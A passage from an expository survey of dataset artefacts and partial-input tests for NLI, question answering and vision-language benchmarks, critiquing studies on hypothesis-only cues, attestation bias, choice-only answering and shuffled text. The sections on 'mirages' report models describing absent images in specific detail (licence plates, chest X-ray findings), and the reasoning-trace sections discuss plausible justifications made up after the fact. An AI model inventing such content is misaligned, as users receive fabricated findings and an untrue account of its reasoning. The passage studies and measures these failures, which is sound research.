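| Contradiction | sleeping (84%) | swimming (92%) | sleeping (82%) |

LLMs write hypotheses much as people do, using general words for entailments, invented relationships and motives for neutral sentences, and an incompatible activity for contradictions. BERT trained on SNLI's hypotheses scored higher on GPT-4's hypotheses (88%) than on SNLI's own (72%). A simple classifier using ten well-chosen words scored over 60% on each LLM dataset but barely beat the baseline on SNLI.

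Llama-2 also copied from its prompt. "Someone" and "catch", two of its strongest cues for neutral, appear in the prompt's example of a neutral sentence. "Someone" occurred 4,092 times, almost always in neutral hypotheses. This copying makes it a little more likely that the example in the guidelines influenced the human workers too.

The comparison with people is not quite fair. SNLI had many workers with different habits, who were asked not to reuse sentences. Each LLM dataset is more like the work of one person who writes over 40,000 contradictions without remembering the previous ones. Proebsting and Poliak also used only one prompt, and all three models date from 2023. The study therefore tests the unfiltered output of LLMs given SNLI's instructions, and a more careful procedure might do better.

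### Trying to write the cues out

Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues (2026), in *SEA-NLI*, tried such a procedure. Their dataset has 2,160 pairs about Southeast Asian culture, in English and eight regional languages. For example, "Dan bought a Golden Pillow from a Thai fruit stall" contradicts "Dan bought a bedding item", because Golden Pillow is a variety of durian. GPT-5.2 wrote the pairs under rules meant to prevent the known artefacts. It was not allowed to form a contradiction just by adding "not", use hedges such as "might" in neutral hypotheses, or write hypotheses for the same premise that differed in length by more than four words.

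The researchers then ran a word-counting classifier and the entailment model DeBERTa-v3 on the results, and kept only the pairs that both got wrong. Of the 23,712 candidates, 2.07% passed the first round. They had GPT-5.2 rewrite the rest and tested those again. Native speakers checked the final pairs.

Chomphooyod and colleagues looked for leftover cues by giving two versions of Gemma, a 27-billion-parameter LLM, the hypotheses without the premises. The models scored between 21 and 29, below the chance level the researchers set at 33.3, compared with 77 to 88 on whole pairs. The researchers conclude that the dataset is robust against simple artefacts.

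That conclusion is too strong, for two reasons. First, the scores are F1 averaged over the labels. For each label, F1 combines the share of the model's answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds. A model that always answered "neutral" on a balanced three-label dataset would be right 33.3% of the time but would have an average F1 of only 16.7. We would therefore expect a score in the twenties from a model that mostly answers "neutral" when the premise is missing, which is sensible behavior.

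The second reason is that nobody trained these models on SEA-NLI's hypotheses, so they couldn't learn its particular cues. The 2018 classifiers could learn the cues of the datasets they were tested on. Filtering can also create new cues, as Gururangan and colleagues found when they considered it for SNLI. If someone removes all the contradictions that contain "no", the word remains mostly in entailments and neutral sentences and becomes a cue against contradiction. A trained classifier could learn this, but an LLM that relied on the usual association would get it wrong.

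SEA-NLI contains at least one pattern that a model could use without reading the premise. Chomphooyod and colleagues tried a rule that labels the longest hypotheses as entailments, the middle ones as contradictions and the shortest as neutral. It scored 39.0 on the normal part of the dataset, down from 51.0 before filtering, but 54.0 on the hard part. They attribute the higher score to a surplus of entailments in the hard part. Filtering seems to have weakened the old cues, but only a classifier trained on the hypotheses alone could show how many are left.

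### When the hypothesis is a known fact

A model can sometimes answer correctly without a premise for reasons other than quirks of writing. Some hypotheses in the SPR dataset are about whether someone or something in a sentence was sentient. Poliak and colleagues' classifier got 94.4% of these right without seeing the premises, against a baseline of 76.3%. It accepted "Mr. Falls was sentient" and rejected "The campaign was sentient". Both answers are reasonable without a premise, because people are sentient and campaigns are not.

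LLMs learn many facts of this kind in pre-training. In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether these facts affect the models' judgements of entailment. They used a dataset in which each sentence links two things with one verb phrase. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" entails "George Bush is a politician from Texas".

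First, they asked each model whether the hypothesis was true, false or unknown, without a premise. They then replaced the verb phrase in the premise with a random one that fits the same kinds of things, such as "George Bush resided in Texas", and asked whether the new premise entailed the old hypothesis. It almost never does, so a model that judges only what follows from the premise should almost never say that it does. McKenna and colleagues named the tendency to say so anyway, when the model takes the hypothesis to be true, attestation bias. (A statement is "attested" if it appears in some form in the training text.)

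With random premises, LLaMA-65B was 1.9 times as likely to answer "entailment" when it had called the hypothesis true as when it had not. The ratio was 2.2 for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 for PaLM-540B. The researchers also tried telling GPT-3.5 to ignore whether the statements were true. The table shows how often it answered "entailment".

| Premise | Told to ignore truth? | Hypothesis called true | Hypothesis not called true |
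|---|---|---|---|
| Original | no | 77.6% | 63.6% |
| Original | yes | 74.3% | 57.8% |
| Random | no | 41.3% | 18.8% |
| Random | yes | 39.0% | 17.6% |

The instruction made little difference. Replacing the premise nearly halved the rate of "entailment" answers for hypotheses that GPT-3.5 had labeled true, so the model did use the premise to some extent. But its answers also depended on whether the hypothesis was true, which they should not have.

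McKenna and colleagues checked the random premises by hand and found that 9.6% of them entailed the hypothesis by accident, so some of the answers counted as wrong were right. These cases could produce a gap of more than 20 points only if they were spread very unevenly between the two columns.

A more serious worry is that the true hypotheses might differ from the others in wording as well as truth. McKenna and colleagues' second experiment helps with this by changing the names but keeping the verb phrases. For example, "India exports tons of rice" entails "India exports rice". The entailment still holds if India becomes Helsinki and rice becomes Granny Smith apples, but a model is unlikely to have read that Helsinki exports those apples. GPT-3.5 recognised 92.3% of the entailments with the original names, 66.5% with rarely mentioned names and 55.3% with frequently mentioned ones. With the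 frequent names, PaLM fell from 76.2% to 52.4% and LLaMA from 68.4% to 53.7%. The unchanged verb phrases cannot explain these drops.

The bias is easy to miss on a normal test because truth and entailment often go together. "Google bought YouTube" entails "Google owns YouTube", which is also true, so a model can get the right label just by judging that the hypothesis is true. But "Google owns YouTube" does not entail "Google bought YouTube", although both are true. McKenna and colleagues divided the test pairs by whether the model's own judgment of the hypothesis as true or false would lead to the correct label. On a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect, GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 on pairs where it would and 10.8 on pairs where it would not. In a smaller test, GPT-4 also did substantially worse on pairs where relying on the truth of the hypothesis, as judged by a majority of the three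 other models, would lead to the wrong label.

Later work has tried to exploit the bias or train it away. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models*, had an LLM turn a premise into a set of attested alternatives, then combined its answers to the resulting entailment questions. Cheng, Li and colleagues, in *Neutralizing Bias in LLM Reasoning using Entailment Graphs*, reduced false "entailment" answers by fine-tuning LLMs on counterfactual examples, in which the inference is valid but the statements are not facts the model could remember. But Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025), in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, found that training on such examples strengthened a different shortcut, answering "entailment" when the verb in the hypothesis is more common than the one in the premise.

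This shortcut often works because general words tend to be more common than specific ones. "X whispers to Y" entails "X talks to Y", and "talk" is the more common verb. Before the extra training, LLaMA-3-8B scored 74.0 on pairs that fit the pattern and 61.7 on pairs that went against it (random guessing would give about 50). Afterwards it scored 85.2 and 62.5, so almost all of the improvement was on pairs where the shortcut gives the right answer. A model needs the premise to compare the verbs, but this comparison is still a long way from working out what follows.

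Cheng, Wang and Steedman measured the frequency shortcut, not attestation bias, and the largest model they tested, LLaMA-3-70B, is far behind the best models of 2026. How strong attestation bias is in the newest models is an open question. Those models may also have memorized the test pairs, a possibility that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis weighed in 2026 against reliance on cues.

A hypothesis-only classifier and an LLM with attestation bias can both give an answer that the premise does not support, but the classifier relies on the hypothesis's wording, while the LLM relies on whether it has learned that the hypothesis is true. The classifier answers "contradiction" for "A man is sleeping" because of how SNLI's workers used the word "sleeping". The sentence describes an unnamed man in a photo, so there is no fact for a model to have learned. Dataset writers can correct for wording by using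 "sleeping" equally often under all three labels, but that would not stop a model from using what it has learned about the world, such as that Google owns YouTube.

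## Can a model answer when the question, the passage or the picture is missing?

Hypothesis-only classifiers measure how well a dataset's labels can be predicted without the premise. Researchers have run the same kind of test on question answering by hiding the question, the passage or the picture. Models often still score well above chance, for reasons that range from patterns in the dataset that reveal the answer to sensible guesses that a person could also make.

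### Reading comprehension with half the input

Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, tested five datasets with either the question or the passage removed. To remove the question, they gave each passage a randomly chosen question and kept the original answer. To remove the passage, they replaced it with random words and scattered the possible answers among them, because most of the models had to pick their answer from the passage. The table shows the results for their stronger models. Scores are accuracies, except for SQuAD, where they are F1 scores.

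| Dataset | Task | Whole input | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBT, names | fill in a name missing from a children's story | 74.9 | 50.6 | 40.8 |
| CBT, common nouns | fill in a noun missing from a children's story | 70.7 | 54.0 | 36.7 |
| Who-did-What | fill in a person missing from a news sentence | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
| CNN | fill in a name missing from a news summary | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
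| SQuAD | find the answer to a question in a passage | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |

The accuracy expected from random guessing differs a lot between these tasks. It is 10% for CBT, which offers ten candidates, and roughly 29% for Who-did-What, which offers 3.5 on average. A CNN article contains about 26 names, so guessing would give about 4%. Kaushik and Lipton call CNN the most carefully designed of the fill-in-the-blank datasets, but its passage-only score is still almost ten times the chance rate, probably because a news summary tends to mention the most prominent people and places in the article. CNN's designers had replaced all names with codes to stop models from using outside information about real people, which may explain why the question-only score is low.

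A good question-only score on the Children's Book Test (CBT) does not necessarily mean that a model relies on cues that make no sense to people. The "question" is the next sentence of the story with one word missing, and the rest of that sentence often narrows down the word. A person can fill in "She put the cup ___ the table" without reading the previous 20 sentences. A weaker model scored slightly higher without the story than with it on both missing verbs (55.7% versus 52.5%) and missing prepositions (56.9% versus 55.2%).

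The fifth dataset, bAbI, consists of 20 tasks that software generated from templates, using a vocabulary of 150 words. On one task, Kaushik and Lipton's model scored 91% from the question alone and 93% with both the question and the passage. On another, it scored 60% from the passage alone but 39% when it also had the right questions, so it had evidently not learned to use them.

SQuAD seems to be the hardest dataset to answer from partial input, and Kaushik and Lipton describe it as unusually carefully designed. But the passage-only score has a low ceiling. A paragraph can have up to five questions, and a model that can't see which one it is answering can at best pick the most likely answer each time. If all five answers differ, it will be right about once in five. The score of 14.8 is not far below that, so the model may have been quite good at finding things worth asking about. Longpre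 and colleagues' figure of 40% for empty questions is much higher than this ceiling, and it is unclear why.

### What a model can do with "Who"

Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, trained BERT on whole questions and shortened the questions only at test time. "Who was the Norse leader" became "Who was", then "Who", then nothing. They used five datasets: SQuAD 2.0, TriviaQA (trivia questions), Natural Questions (Google searches), QuAC (questions from conversations about Wikipedia articles) and NewsQA (questions about CNN articles). The table gives F1 scores.

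| Dataset | No words | First word | First half | Whole question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 49.5 | 22.8 | 36.4 | 75.6 |
| TriviaQA | 30.4 | 31.8 | 45.8 | 58.7 |
| Natural Questions | 32.7 | 50.3 | 61.4 | 73.5 |
| QuAC | 20.2 | 22.4 | 25.2 | 33.3 |
| NewsQA | 13.4 | 26.3 | 43.6 | 60.1 |

On SQuAD 2.0, BERT scored more than twice as high with no question as with only the first word. Sen and Saffari attribute this mainly to unanswerable questions, where the correct response is that the passage contains no answer. About half of the SQuAD 2.0 test questions are unanswerable, so a model that never answered would score about 50. BERT scored 49.5 with no question, probably because it usually declined to answer, as a sensible reader would. DrQA could not decline when it saw only "did". The other four test sets also include unanswerable questions, so their "no words" scores may partly reflect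 declining too.

The first-word scores are better evidence of answering from a fragment. On Natural Questions, BERT kept 68% of its F1 score when it saw only a word such as "who" or "when". To find out how, Sen and Saffari wrote a rule that uses software for recognising names and dates:

- for "who", return the first person in the passage
- for "when", return the first date
- for "where", return the first location
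- for "what", return the first organisation, event or work of art

The rule correctly answers the question about the Norse leader if Rollo is the first person named in the passage about the Normans. It scored 35.9 on Natural Questions, 30.0 on SQuAD 2.0, 25.2 on TriviaQA, 17.2 on QuAC and 11.3 on NewsQA. On SQuAD 2.0, it scored higher than BERT did with the same single word. Some of the rule's points may come from unanswerable questions, if it returned nothing when the passage had no suitable name.

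The rule shows that answers to these questions can be guessed from a type of answer and a position in the text, but not that BERT follows the rule when it has the whole question. BERT's score on Natural Questions rose from 50.3 to 73.5 when it also had the other words in the question, so it used them for at least some of the questions. The fragment "who" also makes sense to people, since someone given only "who" and a passage would look for a person too.

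### Multiple choice with only the choices

Hiding the question in a multiple-choice test leaves only the answer options. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, tested 12 LLMs this way on 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks: ARC (school science), MMLU (57 mostly academic subjects) and Super GPQA (graduate-level questions). The prompt stated that the question was missing and instructed the model to use "any strategy necessary" to find the right answer.

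All 12 models scored well above chance without the question. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, where guessing among four choices would give about 25%. On ARC and MMLU, the models did much better when they could see the question, so the choices alone can't account for their normal scores. On Super GPQA, however, GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R scored about the same with and without the question when they answered immediately. The difference between the two scores grew when the models reasoned first.

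Reasoning before answering helped less when the question was hidden. It significantly raised accuracy in 15 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark, compared with 25 (27 according to the paper's introduction) when the question was visible. On ARC without questions, GPT-5 Mini improved from 46.4% to 52.9%, but Command R fell from 45.3% to 44.4%. Making GPT-5 Mini reason for longer added little more.

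The prompt pushed the models to answer, so Balepur and colleagues also tried adding "I don't know" as a fifth choice. GPT-5 Mini's score on ARC fell to 48.5%, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's rose slightly, from 44.4% to 45.3%. With a more standard prompt that didn't mention any strategy, some scores fell further, mainly because models declined to answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's score, for example, dropped from 48.4% to 41.3%. How often the models answer depends partly on the instructions, but even the lowest of these scores is far above 25%.

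### How the models say they did it

The LLMs write out their reasoning, so people can read how a model explains its choice. Balepur and colleagues sorted 180 of these explanations, or reasoning traces, from three of the models, which had answered ARC items without seeing the question. They found five strategies: recalling facts about the choices, ruling out choices that were false in themselves, looking for patterns among the choices, guessing the missing question, and using a shallow cue. In one example of a shallow cue, a model picked 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number.

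A model can do well by guessing the missing question. Given the answer choices "oil", "coal", "trees" and "aluminum", one model identified trees as the only renewable option, inferred that the question was probably "Which of the following is a renewable resource?" and chose trees. It also considered a question about metals, which would have made aluminum correct, but rated this less likely. This is competent reasoning that uses the knowledge the question was meant to test.

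When a model guessed a question and got the answer right, the guessed question meant the same as the hidden one in 83% of cases on ARC and 77% on MMLU. When it got the answer wrong, the figures were 9% and 13%. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because a guessed question whose answer is "aluminum" can hardly match an original whose answer is "trees". The traces also don't show whether the model worked out the question first or picked an answer for another reason and then thought of a question to fit. Simply trying to guess the question had no clear link with success in the ARC traces, whereas using a shallow cue roughly halved the odds of a right answer. On MMLU, no strategy had a clear link with success or failure.

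A model could also have remembered the question from its training data. None of the guesses matched the original word for word, but Balepur and colleagues say they can't rule out memorization. *From Small to Large* (2026) describes a similar test of twelve newer models on four medical benchmarks. The strongest model reconstructed about 25% of the hidden questions from the four answer choices, and models that reconstructed more questions also had higher multiple-choice scores. Either memory or medical knowledge could produce that pattern, so a reconstructed question doesn't prove that the benchmark was in the training data.

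### The car engine and the gas stove

Gemini 2.5 Pro answered one ARC question correctly without seeing the question, only the choices: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. It chose the car engine on the grounds that most of the other things belong in a kitchen. The question asked what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat, and the car engine is the right answer because it burns fuel.

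Balepur and colleagues then replaced "car engine" with "gas stove". A gas stove also burns fuel, so it is still the right answer, but it is no longer the odd one out. Without the question, Gemini now chose the glass bottle, because the other three have to do with heating or preserving food. If it had inferred a question about heat-releasing reactions, it should have chosen the stove. The change supports Gemini's first explanation, that it was looking for the odd one out.

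This is stronger evidence than the trace alone, but it comes from one question and only covers what Gemini did when that question was missing. With the question in view, Gemini could have picked the car engine because it knows what an exothermic reaction is. Testing this would require showing it the whole question in both versions and checking whether it is less accurate when the odd one out is removed.

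Balepur and colleagues ran three broader checks on the traces. First, models mostly gave the same answer with and without reasoning, so the reasoning had not replaced their usual way of choosing. Second, more than 90% of the time, GPT-5 could tell from a trace which answer the model had picked. Third, they planted oddities in the choices of 42 questions, such as a duplicate of the right answer or the word "banana" in a list of scientific aims. The models always either mentioned the oddity or changed their answer.

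These checks rule out traces that have nothing to do with the answer. They are less good at detecting a plausible justification that a model makes up for an answer it would have given anyway, since that would also point to the chosen answer. A duplicate choice is also easy to notice and mention, but a model might not mention a slight preference for longer or more specific choices, just as BERT's preference for certain words in a hypothesis came with no explanation. Balepur and colleagues seem right to treat the traces as "soft evidence".

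### Separating a shallow cue from a reconstructed question

If a model can answer by working out the question, its score without the question doesn't tell us how many giveaways a benchmark contains. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, built a tool that tries to separate the two. It has GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet answer from the choices and then guess the question. Another LLM judges whether the guess means the same as the original. The tool reports a shortcut only if both of these hold, going by the majority of the three models:

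1. The models find the right answer from the choices alone.
2. The question they guess does not match the original.

In one illustration, the choices include styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might choose the soda can because it is the only drink. Or it might notice that the other items are hard to dispose of, infer that the question is about recycling, and choose the soda can for that reason. Both routes lead to the same answer, but only the first counts as a shortcut.

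On 271 questions that people had also judged, GPT-5 agreed with them about the match 82% of the time, compared with 64% for always answering "no shortcut". Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.61. GPT-5's judgments are therefore useful for comparing benchmarks but too unreliable to settle individual cases.

Across 12 benchmarks, the tool found shortcuts in far fewer questions than the models could answer from the choices alone. The biggest gap was on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, where the models could answer 83% of the questions from the choices but the tool found shortcuts in only 6%. TruthfulQA's choices are often complete statements, so a model can probably recognise the true one and infer the question. The tool found shortcuts in 12% of MMLU questions, 23% of SocialIQA questions, which are about everyday social situations, and 31% of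 HellaSwag questions, which ask for the most plausible continuation of a text.

The rule can err in both directions. It counts a lucky answer as a shortcut if the model guesses the question wrong, and lucky answers are common with four choices. It can also miss a real shortcut, because the models answer first and guess the question afterwards. A model that picked the soda can because it was the only drink might still come up with a recycling question. A remembered question also counts as a successful guess. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues found 47% of the TruthfulQA questions online, so memory may explain part of the fall from 83% to 6%.

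They also tested whether shortcuts help models when the question is visible. Averaged over the benchmarks, ten LLMs scored 73% on questions with shortcuts and 77% on the rest, and removing the questions with shortcuts didn't change the models' ranking. If models often used shortcuts in normal tests, we might expect higher scores on the questions that have them. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because the group without shortcuts includes questions that a model can reconstruct from the choices, and these are probably easy. The results suggest that shortcuts don't decide which model scores highest, but models may still use them.

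### Questions about pictures that aren't there

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked vision-language models, which are LLMs that can also take images as input, about images without attaching any. They call a reply a mirage if the model describes the absent image without expressing doubt or saying that it is missing. They wrote 200 questions, such as "What is the license plate number shown?", in 20 categories and had GPT-5 judge the replies. The models they tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average.

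Some of the invented details are specific. Gemini 3 Pro gave the number of a Texas license plate as "BYR 3342" and counted 98 people in a crowd. GPT-5 wrote a chest X-ray report with separate findings for the heart and lungs, and concluded that there was no acute abnormality. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Neither model had a slide, and because their answers differed, at least one was not describing a standard example.

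The rate depended on the wording of the request. A common instruction to base statements on "the visual evidence in the data" raised it to between 90% and 100% for most models. The companies' chat apps flagged the missing image more often than the same models did when programs called them directly, but adding "Number of attachments: 1" largely removed the difference. That line is a false statement by the user, which makes the error more understandable. A question such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" also implies that there is an X-ray, but a person who received it with no attachment would ask for one.

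### How much of the score survives without the image

Asadi and colleagues then ran existing benchmarks without their images. For each model and benchmark, they calculated a mirage score:

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images × 100%

The tests covered GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks. Three are medical or biological (VQA-RAD, MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM), and three cover general knowledge and video (MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME). The models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average, and the averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%.

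The formula doesn't subtract what a model would get by guessing. On yes/no questions like those in VQA-RAD, guessing gives about 50%. A model that scored 75% with images and guessed without them would therefore have a mirage score of 67%, although it got nothing from the text. Asadi and colleagues give enough figures to make the correction for three benchmarks. If c is the chance level, the corrected score is

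(accuracy without images − c) / (accuracy with images − c)

The table uses c = 25% for MMMU-Pro, which has four choices, and c = 20% for the other two, which have five.

| Model | Benchmark | Without images | With images | Mirage score | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | MMMU-Pro | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% | 45% |
| GPT-5.1 | MedXpertQA-MM | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 52% |
| GPT-5.1 | MicroVQA | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 57% |
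| Gemini 3 Pro | MMMU-Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 55% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | MedXpertQA-MM | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | MicroVQA | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% | 25% |

Correcting for chance makes the effect smaller, but much of it remains. On MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 got more than half of its above-chance accuracy without seeing the microscope images. The figures for Gemini 3 Pro conflict with the paper's claim that accuracy without images always exceeded what the images added. On MedXpertQA-MM, for example, its accuracy was 37.9% without images, and the images added 39.9 points. The counts behind the table may come from a different run.

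A correct answer without the image can be reasonable, since many medical questions describe the patient in words and a doctor could sometimes make a good guess from the description. Asadi and colleagues object that the benchmark then doesn't measure vision, and that the model's explanation cites visual details from an image it was never given.

They suspect that models also use patterns that people can't easily spot. When they told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess, it did worse than when they didn't mention the removal. On MMMU-Pro, it did better without the warning in 23 subject categories, worse in five and equally well in two. They conclude that the model works differently when it responds as if an image were present. However, they tested only one model, and the warning also asked it to explain its choice, so the two prompts differed in more than one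 way.

Asadi and colleagues found better evidence of hidden patterns by training a small text-only LLM, with three billion parameters, on 100,000 questions from the chest X-ray benchmark ReXVQA without the X-rays. On test questions it had not seen, it outperformed the large vision-language models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Like a hypothesis-only classifier, it could only have learned from the text, so the questions and choices in ReXVQA must contain cues to many of the answers. The larger models had no such training and may not use the same cues.

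### Removing the guessable questions

For a fairer comparison, Asadi and colleagues dropped every question that GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 3 Pro had answered correctly without its image. This removed 75% of MMMU-Pro, 74% of MedXpertQA-MM and 77% of MicroVQA. Much of that could be luck, because if three models guessed independently, at least one would be right on 58% of questions with four choices (1 − 0.75³) and 49% of questions with five (1 − 0.8³).

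On the remaining MicroVQA questions, GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing. A model that merely couldn't read the images would score near 20%. The lower score probably comes from how the questions were selected. The filter keeps only those the model got wrong without the image, and the model often gives the same answer with the image. This suggests that the text strongly influenced GPT-5.1's answers even when the image was there, at least for microscope images.

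MMMU-Pro gave the opposite result. The three models still got 67% to 73% of the remaining questions right with images, although none of them had answered any of those questions correctly without images. So models that invent images when they have none can make good use of real ones, and how much they do so varies with the subject.

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, found the same variation across ten kinds of image. Depending on the kind, seeing the image raised accuracy by anything from 1.2 to 77.3 percentage points. They also explain why training may do little to discourage a model from ignoring images. Let A be the answer, Q the question and V the image. The lowest average loss a model can reach without using the image exceeds the lowest it can reach with it by

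H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

where H is the uncertainty that remains about the answer, measured as the average of −log p for the right answer. Suppose a model could give the right answer a probability of 0.8 from the question and 0.9 with the image as well. Ignoring the image would then cost it only 0.223 − 0.105 = 0.118. When the text nearly settles the answer, the model has little to gain in training from looking. (Ahmed and colleagues also trained models to decline when the image is blank or wrong.)

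Later tests still find mirages, and *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah and colleagues, 2026) reports rates between 57.3% and 75.0% for 14 models that lacked relevant visual evidence. The same behaviour is harder to recognise when the right image is present. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for signs of it in the internal activity of two open models. They labelled an answer "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words with and without the image. They trained a simple classifier to tell these answers from others, using pairs of answers about the same image so that the classifier couldn't infer the label from the topic.

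The classifier was right 72% to 75% of the time on VQA-RAD, whose questions contain little text, and 57% to 68% on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA, where guessing would give 50%. Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that there are two kinds of mirage, one in which the model answers from the text and another in which it forms something like a false image internally and answers from that. They present this as a hypothesis and leave a causal test to future work. Their label also has the weakness of any test that removes part of the input, because a model that answers "yes, there is a fracture" both with and without an X-ray may have used the X-ray when it was there and guessed when it was missing.

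## Do models notice when words are shuffled or deleted by class?

Removing the premise or the picture still leaves a proper sentence, the hypothesis or the question. Researchers have also kept both parts of the input and damaged the sentences, by shuffling the words or by deleting every word of one class, such as the nouns. Input reduction searches for words that can be removed without changing a particular model's answer, whereas a rule such as "delete every noun" treats all inputs alike. The share of answers that stay the same under such a rule therefore describes a model's usual behaviour rather than its worst case.

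A model that detected the scrambling could sensibly respond in more than one way. *UnNatural Language Inference* (Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues, 2021) imagines one model that labels every scrambled pair neutral, because a meaningless string neither entails nor contradicts anything, and another that can't work out the meaning and guesses. A model that ignored word order would give the same label as before. The fine-tuned encoders of 2021 mostly behaved this way.

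### Scrambling both sentences

Sinha and colleagues took entailment pairs from SNLI, MNLI and ANLI and moved every word of each sentence to a new position. In one MNLI pair, the premise describes boats lying within feet of fashionable bars, and the hypothesis is "There are boats close to bars and restaurants". Shuffling turns the hypothesis into "bars restaurants are There and to close boats" and scrambles the premise too. RoBERTa predicts "entailment" for both the original pair and the shuffled one.

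They made 100 scrambled versions of each pair. RoBERTa-large labelled 90.6% of the intact MNLI pairs correctly, and for 98.7% of pairs it gave the correct label to at least one scrambled version. A model that guessed at random among three labels would almost certainly be right at least once in 100 tries, so the second figure is less alarming than it sounds. A model that ignored word order would have stayed at 90.6%, because every version contains the same words. The rise to 98.7% shows that word order affected some of RoBERTa's answers.

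The average over all the versions is more informative. When RoBERTa labelled the intact pair correctly, it also labelled 70.7% of the scrambled versions correctly, about twice the rate expected from guessing. InferSent, an older recurrent network, did so for 84.2%, so it was closer to ignoring word order. On the first round of ANLI, RoBERTa's figure was only 39.2%. The figure for a Chinese entailment dataset was 72.6%, so the effect is not limited to English.

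When a sentence is shuffled, some neighbouring words stay together by chance, and RoBERTa did better on versions where more of them stayed together. But pre-trained models still gave the correct label about 66% of the time on the versions where the fewest did. Sinha and colleagues suspect that these models partly rebuild the sentence from what they have learned about which classes of words usually appear next to each other. The models did better when a word's new neighbours belonged to the classes that usually appear next to it, which is consistent with this idea but doesn't prove it.

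Two experts on entailment, one of them a linguist, labelled 200 scrambled MNLI pairs and got 58.1% and 37.8% right. RoBERTa scored 100% on these pairs, but only because the researchers had picked scrambled versions that it labelled correctly. The experts scored 64.9% and 41.1% on the half of the pairs that RoBERTa had also labelled correctly before scrambling. RoBERTa's 70.7% on unselected versions is a fairer, though still rough, comparison. The better expert was not far below that, and the gap between the two experts was much larger.

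### Nine ways to wreck a hypothesis

Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021), in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, tested RoBERTa-base on text damaged in nine ways. One MNLI hypothesis is "Making certain distinctions is imperative in looking back on the past". Sorting its words alphabetically gives "back certain distinctions imperative in is looking making on past the", but lowers RoBERTa's confidence in "entailment" only from 0.99 to 0.97.

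The main measure is agreement, the share of answers that stay the same after the text is damaged. Guessing would give 33.3%. For the two kinds of damage that copy words from the premise, agreement is instead the share of pairs that the model labels "entailment".

| New hypothesis | Agreement on MNLI |
|---|---|
| Words in alphabetical order | 79.1% |
| Words in reverse order | 76.9% |
| Words in random order | 79.4% |
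| Least important half deleted | 69.4% |
| Least important half replaced with random words | 63.0% |
| Least important half replaced with copies of an important word | 49.7% |
| Ungrammatical text generated from phrases typical of the label | 57.0% |
| Words of the premise in alphabetical order | 90.5% |
| Most important word of the premise, alone | 80.4% |

RoBERTa's average confidence was 94.6% on the damaged MNLI pairs and 98.3% on intact ones. Larger models did not respond better, and neither did recurrent networks, which process words in order.

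Sorting a sentence's words alphabetically can leave some information about the label. The list still contains every word, and someone who had to choose a label could reasonably pick "entailment" when all the words come from the premise. Gupta and colleagues therefore overstate the damage when they say it erases all such information, which is their reason for treating high agreement as a failure.

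The tests with people support them better. Crowdworkers called about 95% of the reordered sentences incomprehensible, compared with 8% of the untouched ones. When they tried to reconstruct damaged pairs and label them, they were right 35% of the time, compared with 77% for intact pairs. The 35% is an average over nine kinds of damage, including three that replace the original hypothesis entirely and so make its label impossible to recover. But if people guessed on those three, they still got only about 36% right on the other six.

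RoBERTa did far better than the crowdworkers on shuffled hypotheses. It was right on 87.3% of intact pairs and kept 79.4% of its answers after the hypotheses were shuffled, so it must have labeled at least two thirds of the shuffled pairs correctly. The crowdworkers were paid by the task and may not have tried as hard as Sinha and colleagues' better expert, but a difference in effort is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

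Gupta and colleagues also fine-tuned RoBERTa only on shuffled examples, and it still reached about 97% of its normal accuracy on intact MNLI pairs. They conclude that the model uses the wrong kind of evidence. But RoBERTa had already learned from a huge amount of ordinary text during pre-training, so it may have needed the shuffled examples only to learn what the three labels mean.

### Deleting every noun

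Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2021), in *NLI Data Sanity Check*, used software to tag each word with its part of speech and then deleted all the words in a class. With nouns deleted, "The man was 6 foot tall" becomes "The was 6", because the software also tagged "tall" as a noun. They fine-tuned BERT on normal MNLI pairs and tested it on damaged ones.

| Deleted from the test pairs | Words removed | BERT's accuracy |
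|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 83.7% |
| Nouns | 81,882 | 69.8% |
| Verbs | 57,914 | 74.0% |
| Determiners ("the", "every") | 32,921 | 79.3% |
| Adjectives | 23,724 | 74.6% |
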